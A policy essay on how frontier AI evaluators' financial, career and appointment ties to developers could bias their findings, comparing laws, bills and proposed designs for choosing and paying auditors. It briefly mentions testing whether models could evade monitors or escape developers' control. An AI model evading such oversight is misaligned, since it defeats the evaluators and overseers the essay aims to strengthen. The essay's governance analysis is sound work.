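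A company could stop giving shares to the people who assess its risks. But if it didn't replace the shares with other pay, researchers who care about money would have more reason to work on making models more capable instead. The company could pay them the same amount in cash or invest it for them in a broad fund of other companies' shares. Either option would cost a fast-growing company some cash, and employees who expect its shares to keep rising might still feel they had lost out.

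Staff who already hold shares pose a harder problem while the company is private, because they may find it difficult to sell them. Once the company is listed on a stock market, it could require anyone with a say over releases to sell on a fixed schedule. Many employees with little influence over releases could keep their shares without much harm to oversight.

Selling their equity wouldn't make these employees independent, since the company would still decide their promotions. But it would remove the most easily measured part of their interest and bring them closer to the standard Anthropic applies to outsiders. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate.

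### A shared outlook

Some objections concern what evaluators believe. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many of its donors consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most serious risks, and they have funded much of the field. Curi reports that critics have singled out individuals at METR for their ties to the movement, and that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing safety groups are too close to the leading AI companies.

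Bass describes the result as an "ideological monoculture" that profits from alarm about AI. This version of the objection is hard to test. Bass argues that METR can't risk harming Anthropic, so a reassuring report would look like bias. He also argues that alarm about AI creates hype for Anthropic's models, so an alarming report would look like bias too.

It is more plausible that people with similar beliefs study and overlook the same dangers. METR, for example, concentrates on whether developers could lose control of AI agents. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most. An evaluator could be honest about the risk of losing control while nobody examined whether a model discriminates against job applicants. But the field is more varied than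 its critics suggest. The Center is a member of the Forum, and Transluce has studied how models behave when people raise mental health problems.

Shared beliefs could also make agreement between evaluators less informative, as shared errors do for AI judges. If the errors of the Forum's twelve members were as closely correlated as those of the nine models in Kohli's experiment, the members would provide about as much evidence as 2.3 independent evaluators. Human experts' errors may well be less correlated. In its letter, the Forum asks companies to bring in several organisations with different viewpoints and let them publish where they disagree, which would help outsiders find out how varied the evaluators' judgements are.

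Evaluators from outside the movement would bring other interests. The defence contractor Booz Allen tests AI systems for clients, and its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations look only at performance and don't measure, for instance, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. His criticism is useful and comes from a different background, but his company sells evaluations. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. Those reviewers would have plenty of expertise but also a strong interest in the outcome.

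### How to read a finding from an evaluator with ties

A financial or career tie gives an evaluator a reason to be biased, but it doesn't show that the evaluator was biased or that the finding is wrong. Industry-funded drug trials were more likely than other trials to favour the sponsor's product, yet many of those products did work.

How much a tie should matter also depends on what the evaluator finds. Suppose that half of all models have a serious fault, and that an evaluator without ties reports 80 percent of these faults while one with ties to the developer reports 60 percent. Neither reports faults that don't exist, so the reader can be sure that any fault either one reports is real. But after a clean report, the chance that the model has a serious fault is still 17 percent if the evaluator has no ties, and 29 percent if it has ties to the developer. A tie to the developer is therefore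 a reason to doubt clean reports more than reported faults, while a tie to a competitor is a reason to do the opposite.

It can be hard to tell which findings an AI developer would welcome. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up was a safety warning, but it may also have appealed to investors shortly before the company's stock market listing. An evaluator hoping for a job at Anthropic could have had reasons to push the figure in either direction.

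Readers can worry less about an evaluator's ties to a developer when they can check the work. If an evaluator with a job offer from the developer publishes the prompts and data, other people can repeat the test. The redactions in METR's November study prevent this, so readers can't check whether one team member's discussions with Anthropic about a job affected the estimate.

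## Who should appoint and pay AI auditors: laws and proposals

Most of the laws and pledges that called for outside checks on frontier AI developers by December 2026 let the developer choose and pay the checker. The alternatives would give those decisions to a licensing office, a common fund, an insurer or a government, each with its own interests.

### What the law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them for serious risks, but may do so themselves. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a model, or appoint experts who are independent of every AI provider to do it. The Commission can ask for access to the model and its source code. The developer then has no control over the evaluator's appointment or pay, and much less control over its access. But the Commission may use this power only when the developer's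 information is insufficient or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk, so it works more like a special inspection than a regular audit.

Developers can sign the Act's code of practice to show that they comply. Tech Policy Press notes that the code requires independent assessments in specified scenarios. The developer still selects the evaluator, and can go without one if the new model is no riskier than a model already shown to be safe, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none. The second exception allows for the small number of qualified evaluators, but a developer that offers poor terms will also find fewer evaluators willing to work for it.

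Connecticut has gone further with IVOs than any other American state. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, describes a law the state enacted in spring 2026. The law sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Certification by an IVO would help a company defend itself in court but would not shield it completely. The developer would typically choose and pay the IVO. Developers also hire their own auditor under SB 315, Illinois's compulsory audit law.

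California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers to report their models' risks, their safeguards and the role outside evaluators played, but it does not require an audit. It also limits financial penalties to $1 million, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*.

A second California bill, SB 813, failed in the 2026 session. It would have let developers earn protection from lawsuits by meeting standards set by a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. This bill carried that risk, because a lenient certificate could have blocked injured people's claims. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026),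 California and dozens of countries still want compulsory audits, though lawmakers have more to learn about the pitfalls.

### The White House accord

The most prominent American commitment to outside auditing is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document named after Trump's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

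1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the auditors' reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so no agency gains the power to act on a bad report. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms the same way. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reported that the government's Super Intelligence Force, which is following up on the accord, has no statutory authority either.

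In early December, the task force and the six companies agreed that each company would hire an external auditor by December 31 and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by January 31, 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules. But the gaps matter because a developer could hire the firm that designed its controls, agree on a narrow scope and still meet its commitment. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by someone in the audit business, adds that without a credible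 audit market, careless firms can undercut careful ones.

The word "independent" can already cover very different relationships. Anthropic mentions the accord when it explains its work with evaluators, including METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and Accenture. METR took no payment for its November study, while Accenture helps businesses adopt Claude. Both relationships appear to satisfy the accord. The signatories could have used a stricter definition from the AI Evaluator Forum, which had published its minimum conditions eleven days earlier with more than 100 signatures.

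### Bills before Congress

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would put two outside checks into federal law. The first would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a third party each year to audit whether they follow their own safety framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, though the developer could pay for the audit.

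The second check applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. A licensed IVO would assess whether their safeguards were adequate, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to weigh benefits such as better medicines against a small chance of mass death, so two honest IVOs could easily disagree. An IVO that wanted to please its client could also easily justify a favorable assessment.

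Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The official in charge could raise this threshold but not lower it. Some dangerous models could therefore fall outside the law as developers learn to train capable ones with less computing power.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the July bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By December, Trahan had a revised version, which Obernolte had not formally joined. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July bill would have stopped states from passing new laws on subjects such as outside auditing. The revision would leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

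Hashim and colleagues also describe two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a government licence before releasing an advanced model, and would use IVOs for the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Congress had passed none of the three proposals by early December, and any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

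### Licensed verifiers that compete

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's version of the independent verification organization (IVO) idea, "regulatory markets", would require developers to pay one of several licensed IVOs for oversight. The policy analyst Dean Ball calls his version "private governance", and the nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation.

Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that rules written today may soon be out of date. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for setting one public standard while letting competing verifiers improve their own methods. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that the industry's specialists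 have more capacity than the Commerce Department, which could concentrate on licensing and step in only when a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

The government controls only the list of licensed IVOs. The developer picks one, pays it, gives it access and can replace it with another. Under the July bill, a bad report would go to the Commerce Department with recommended corrections, and the department would write rules on when correction was compulsory. In Ball's proposal, described in *Liability for misuse of models*, taking part is voluntary, and a developer that meets a licensed body's standards gains protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of a model.

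AI Frontiers objects that an independent verification organization has a reason to be lenient if it depends on developers for business. Evidence from car inspections supports this worry, since stations with more rivals nearby passed more cars.

Under the House of Representatives bill, the government must revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO verified falls short of the standard, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. An IVO that hides a fault therefore risks its whole business. Because the bill doesn't pay for findings, an IVO has less reason to invent faults than an inspector paid for each one, but it might still list every conceivable weakness to protect itself.

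The threat works only if someone discovers that a certified model fell short. For catastrophic risks, that discovery might come only after a catastrophe. To find out sooner, the licensing office would need experts who could recheck the IVOs' work, but a shortage of such experts was a main reason for using IVOs. The office's head would also be a political appointee chosen by the Commerce Secretary.

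Revoking a licence is harder when few other firms can take over the work. In 2005 American prosecutors settled with the accounting firm KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of putting it on trial, partly because Arthur Andersen's collapse had left only four large audit firms. Connecticut's pilot would allow at most five IVOs, so a regulator might hesitate to revoke a licence.

### Client-paid audits with stricter rules

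Brundage and colleagues start from the existing practice, in which developers hire their own auditors, and try to make it harder to abuse. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of checking the company's, and their findings would expire when an important assumption stopped being true, for example because the developer changed the model. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions.

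At the lowest of the four proposed assurance levels, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out any significant deception. An audit labeled as low assurance does less harm than one that customers mistake for a full endorsement.

Much of this can start immediately, an advantage over designs that need a new law or institution. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled conditions, and the developer would give AI auditors access on similar terms. A bad report would go in full to the company's executives and board, and sometimes to a regulator, while the public might see a summary or a redacted version. Any penalty would come mainly from customers, investors and insurers, or from governments that required audits of the AI they buy.

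The developer can still decline to hire the same auditor again. Brundage and colleagues' main protection is an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The nonprofit would probably need to repeat some of the auditors' tests, as the back-checkers in Gujarat did, and not just read their files.

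The American accounting board also shows that a body independent of companies can still depend on politicians. Its chair stepped down in July 2025 at the request of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which appoints the board's members.

AI regulation could also borrow a rule from securities law at little expense. When a company listed in the United States dismisses its auditor, it must announce this within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over its accounts. The auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's disclosure. A similar rule for AI developers would leave them free to change auditors but make it riskier to dismiss one for an unfavorable report.

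### A fund that chooses the assessor

Under the plan in Tech Policy Press, AI developers would neither choose nor directly pay their assessors. They would pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million each for companies that spent between $19 billion and $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set the qualifications for assessors, and choose and pay them. Assessors would rotate away from a company after a set period. They could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

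This is the closest of the five designs to what worked in Gujarat. It could also give small evaluators a steady income. The largest contribution would be $50 million a year from one company, compared with the $71 million in commitments that METR took six months to raise.

The fund can't create experts, though. If eight organisations can assess a particular developer, but three have business ties to it and one has just finished its term as auditor, the fund has four to choose from. Perhaps only one of those specialises in the risk that matters most. Random assignment might send a biosecurity group to study whether a model can evade its monitors.

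Supporters can answer that scarcity comes partly from unreliable funding, and that people will train for this work once they can expect a career in it, but that will take years. Until then, the fund could assign a lead assessor with no ties to the developer and let it subcontract narrow technical questions to specialists, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for other audits.

A voluntary fund would also depend on the continued cooperation of the companies being assessed. Its proponents want the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, to convene the founding members and provide the first money. A company that disliked its assessor could stop contributing or withhold access, and without a law to compel the company, the fund could do little. The nonprofit running the fund might therefore avoid assigning strict assessors to its largest contributors.

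The plan takes inspiration from the German TÜV inspection associations. After a brewery's boiler exploded in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded a common body to inspect and insure boilers. But the breast implant maker PIP chose and paid its own certifier, TÜV Rheinland, a modern organisation in that tradition. A common inspectorate can become a business that competes for clients unless its rules prevent this.

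### Insurers with their own money at stake

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a model's danger would lose its own capital, so it would have a reason to hire good assessors and demand safeguards. The developer would choose the insurer and pay for its assessments through the premium. To get cover, it would have to show the insurer its records. After a bad assessment, the insurer could raise the premium, exclude some uses of the model or refuse cover. The developer could change insurers but couldn't lawfully go ahead uninsured.

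An auditor keeps its fee whether or not the model is safe, whereas a lenient insurer may have to pay for the harm. An insurer might also fund protection that no single developer would pay for. An essay from the Institute for Law & AI compares this to fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, but the owner gains nothing from their safety. A company that insures most of the neighbourhood does gain, because it has to pay when any of the houses it insures burns.

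Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance is unlikely to work without liability, because insurers have an interest in safety only to the extent that developers must pay for harm. If a developer's only exposure were SB 53's limited penalties, an insurer would have little reason to examine the developer closely. For the same reason, insurance is hard to combine with an IVO scheme that protects certified developers from lawsuits.

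The biggest gap in insurance is losses too large for any insurer to pay. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, and the law requires $10 billion of cover. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $10 million. A safeguard that removed the danger would save the insurer only 1% of the expected harm it prevented. An insurer could also collect premiums on such a risk for decades before learning that it had set them too low.

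Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government programme for AI disasters, with charges that depend on each developer's risk. The government would deal with developers directly rather than through private insurers. It could cover far larger losses than private insurers could, but Trout concedes that even a government couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe.

The government could still charge a developer for creating a risk even if nobody could ever pay the resulting claim. But then no insurer would lose money if the estimate of the risk were wrong. An official would have to set the charge, and the quality of the programme would be limited by the quality of the state's own evaluators.

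Developers could also insure one another. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that if each company had to pay part of the cost of its rivals' catastrophic failures, the companies would have reason to monitor each other and share safety methods. Many large American law firms already belong to mutual insurers, even though they compete with each other. Owners of American nuclear reactors must contribute, up to a fixed limit, when an accident at someone else's plant costs more than that plant's private insurance covers.

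Rival companies have the expertise that outside assessors often lack, and shared costs would give them a reason to be strict with each other. But they would also share an interest in persuading the public that the danger was small, so this kind of monitoring would be better at correcting one reckless company than an overconfident industry. It also wouldn't help with a disaster that bankrupted all of them.

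### Government evaluators

The British government created what is now the UK AI Security Institute in 2023. The government appoints and pays the staff, and AI developers can't dismiss them. State evaluators can also use secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that no private auditor could lawfully have, and they can compare several companies' models without working for any of them.

The institute has needed developers' consent to get access to unreleased models. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading companies had not yet given it the early access they had promised. Access has since improved, but an evaluator that needs consent can only work on terms that developers accept. After a bad report, the institute can warn the developer and ministers, but it has no power of its own to stop a release.

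The final version of President Trump's June executive order on AI was easier on developers than an earlier draft. It asked for access to advanced models a month before publication, instead of 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order.

Ministers can also weaken a state evaluator by changing what it studies, even if nobody alters its findings. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and presented the change as support for innovation. Both institutes kept testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks. But each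 government also wants its AI industry to grow, much as the Japanese ministry that housed the nuclear regulator wanted more nuclear power.

Secrecy makes such influence harder to detect. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the confidential voluntary framework behind the June order. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether evaluators apply the same standard to every company.

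The SAFE AI Act would end the reliance on companies' goodwill by letting government evaluators test models before a company used them internally or released them, and by letting the Commerce Secretary block a release. The Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The bill would also increase the risk of political control, because the Secretary is a member of the president's cabinet.

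A law could reduce this danger by giving the evaluation body its own budget and its head a fixed term, and by requiring the body to publish its methods and explain any test it dropped. Testing by more than one country would also help, because a government would find it harder to hide results that another government also holds. The British and American institutes, for example, jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024.

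### Which ties each design cuts

The table shows how each design would affect an overseer's five ties to the developer. "Reduces" means that part of the tie remains. The entries for IVOs follow the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| Design | Money | Appointment | Access | Publication | Career |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competing licensed IVOs | Reduces | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces | Reduces |
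| Client-paid audits with safeguards | Reduces | Reduces | Leaves | Reduces | Reduces |
| Pooled fund | Removes | Removes | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Compulsory insurance | Reduces | Leaves | Reduces | Leaves | Leaves |
| State evaluators, by agreement | Removes | Removes | Leaves | Reduces | Leaves |
| State evaluators with legal powers | Removes | Removes | Removes | Reduces | Leaves |

No design fully removes the career tie, because evaluators can nearly always earn more at a developer. Cooling-off periods could be added to any of the six arrangements, and so could a legal right of access. The right of access would help the pooled fund most, which already removes the ties of money and appointment.

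Congress could combine several of these designs by keeping the FRONTIER Act's licensed IVOs but having the licensing office assign them to developers and pay them from a levy on the industry. Supporters of IVOs would object that this removes the competition meant to improve the IVOs' methods. The office could preserve some competition by planting known faults in test models and giving more work to the IVOs that find them, so that IVOs compete to find faults rather than to please developers.
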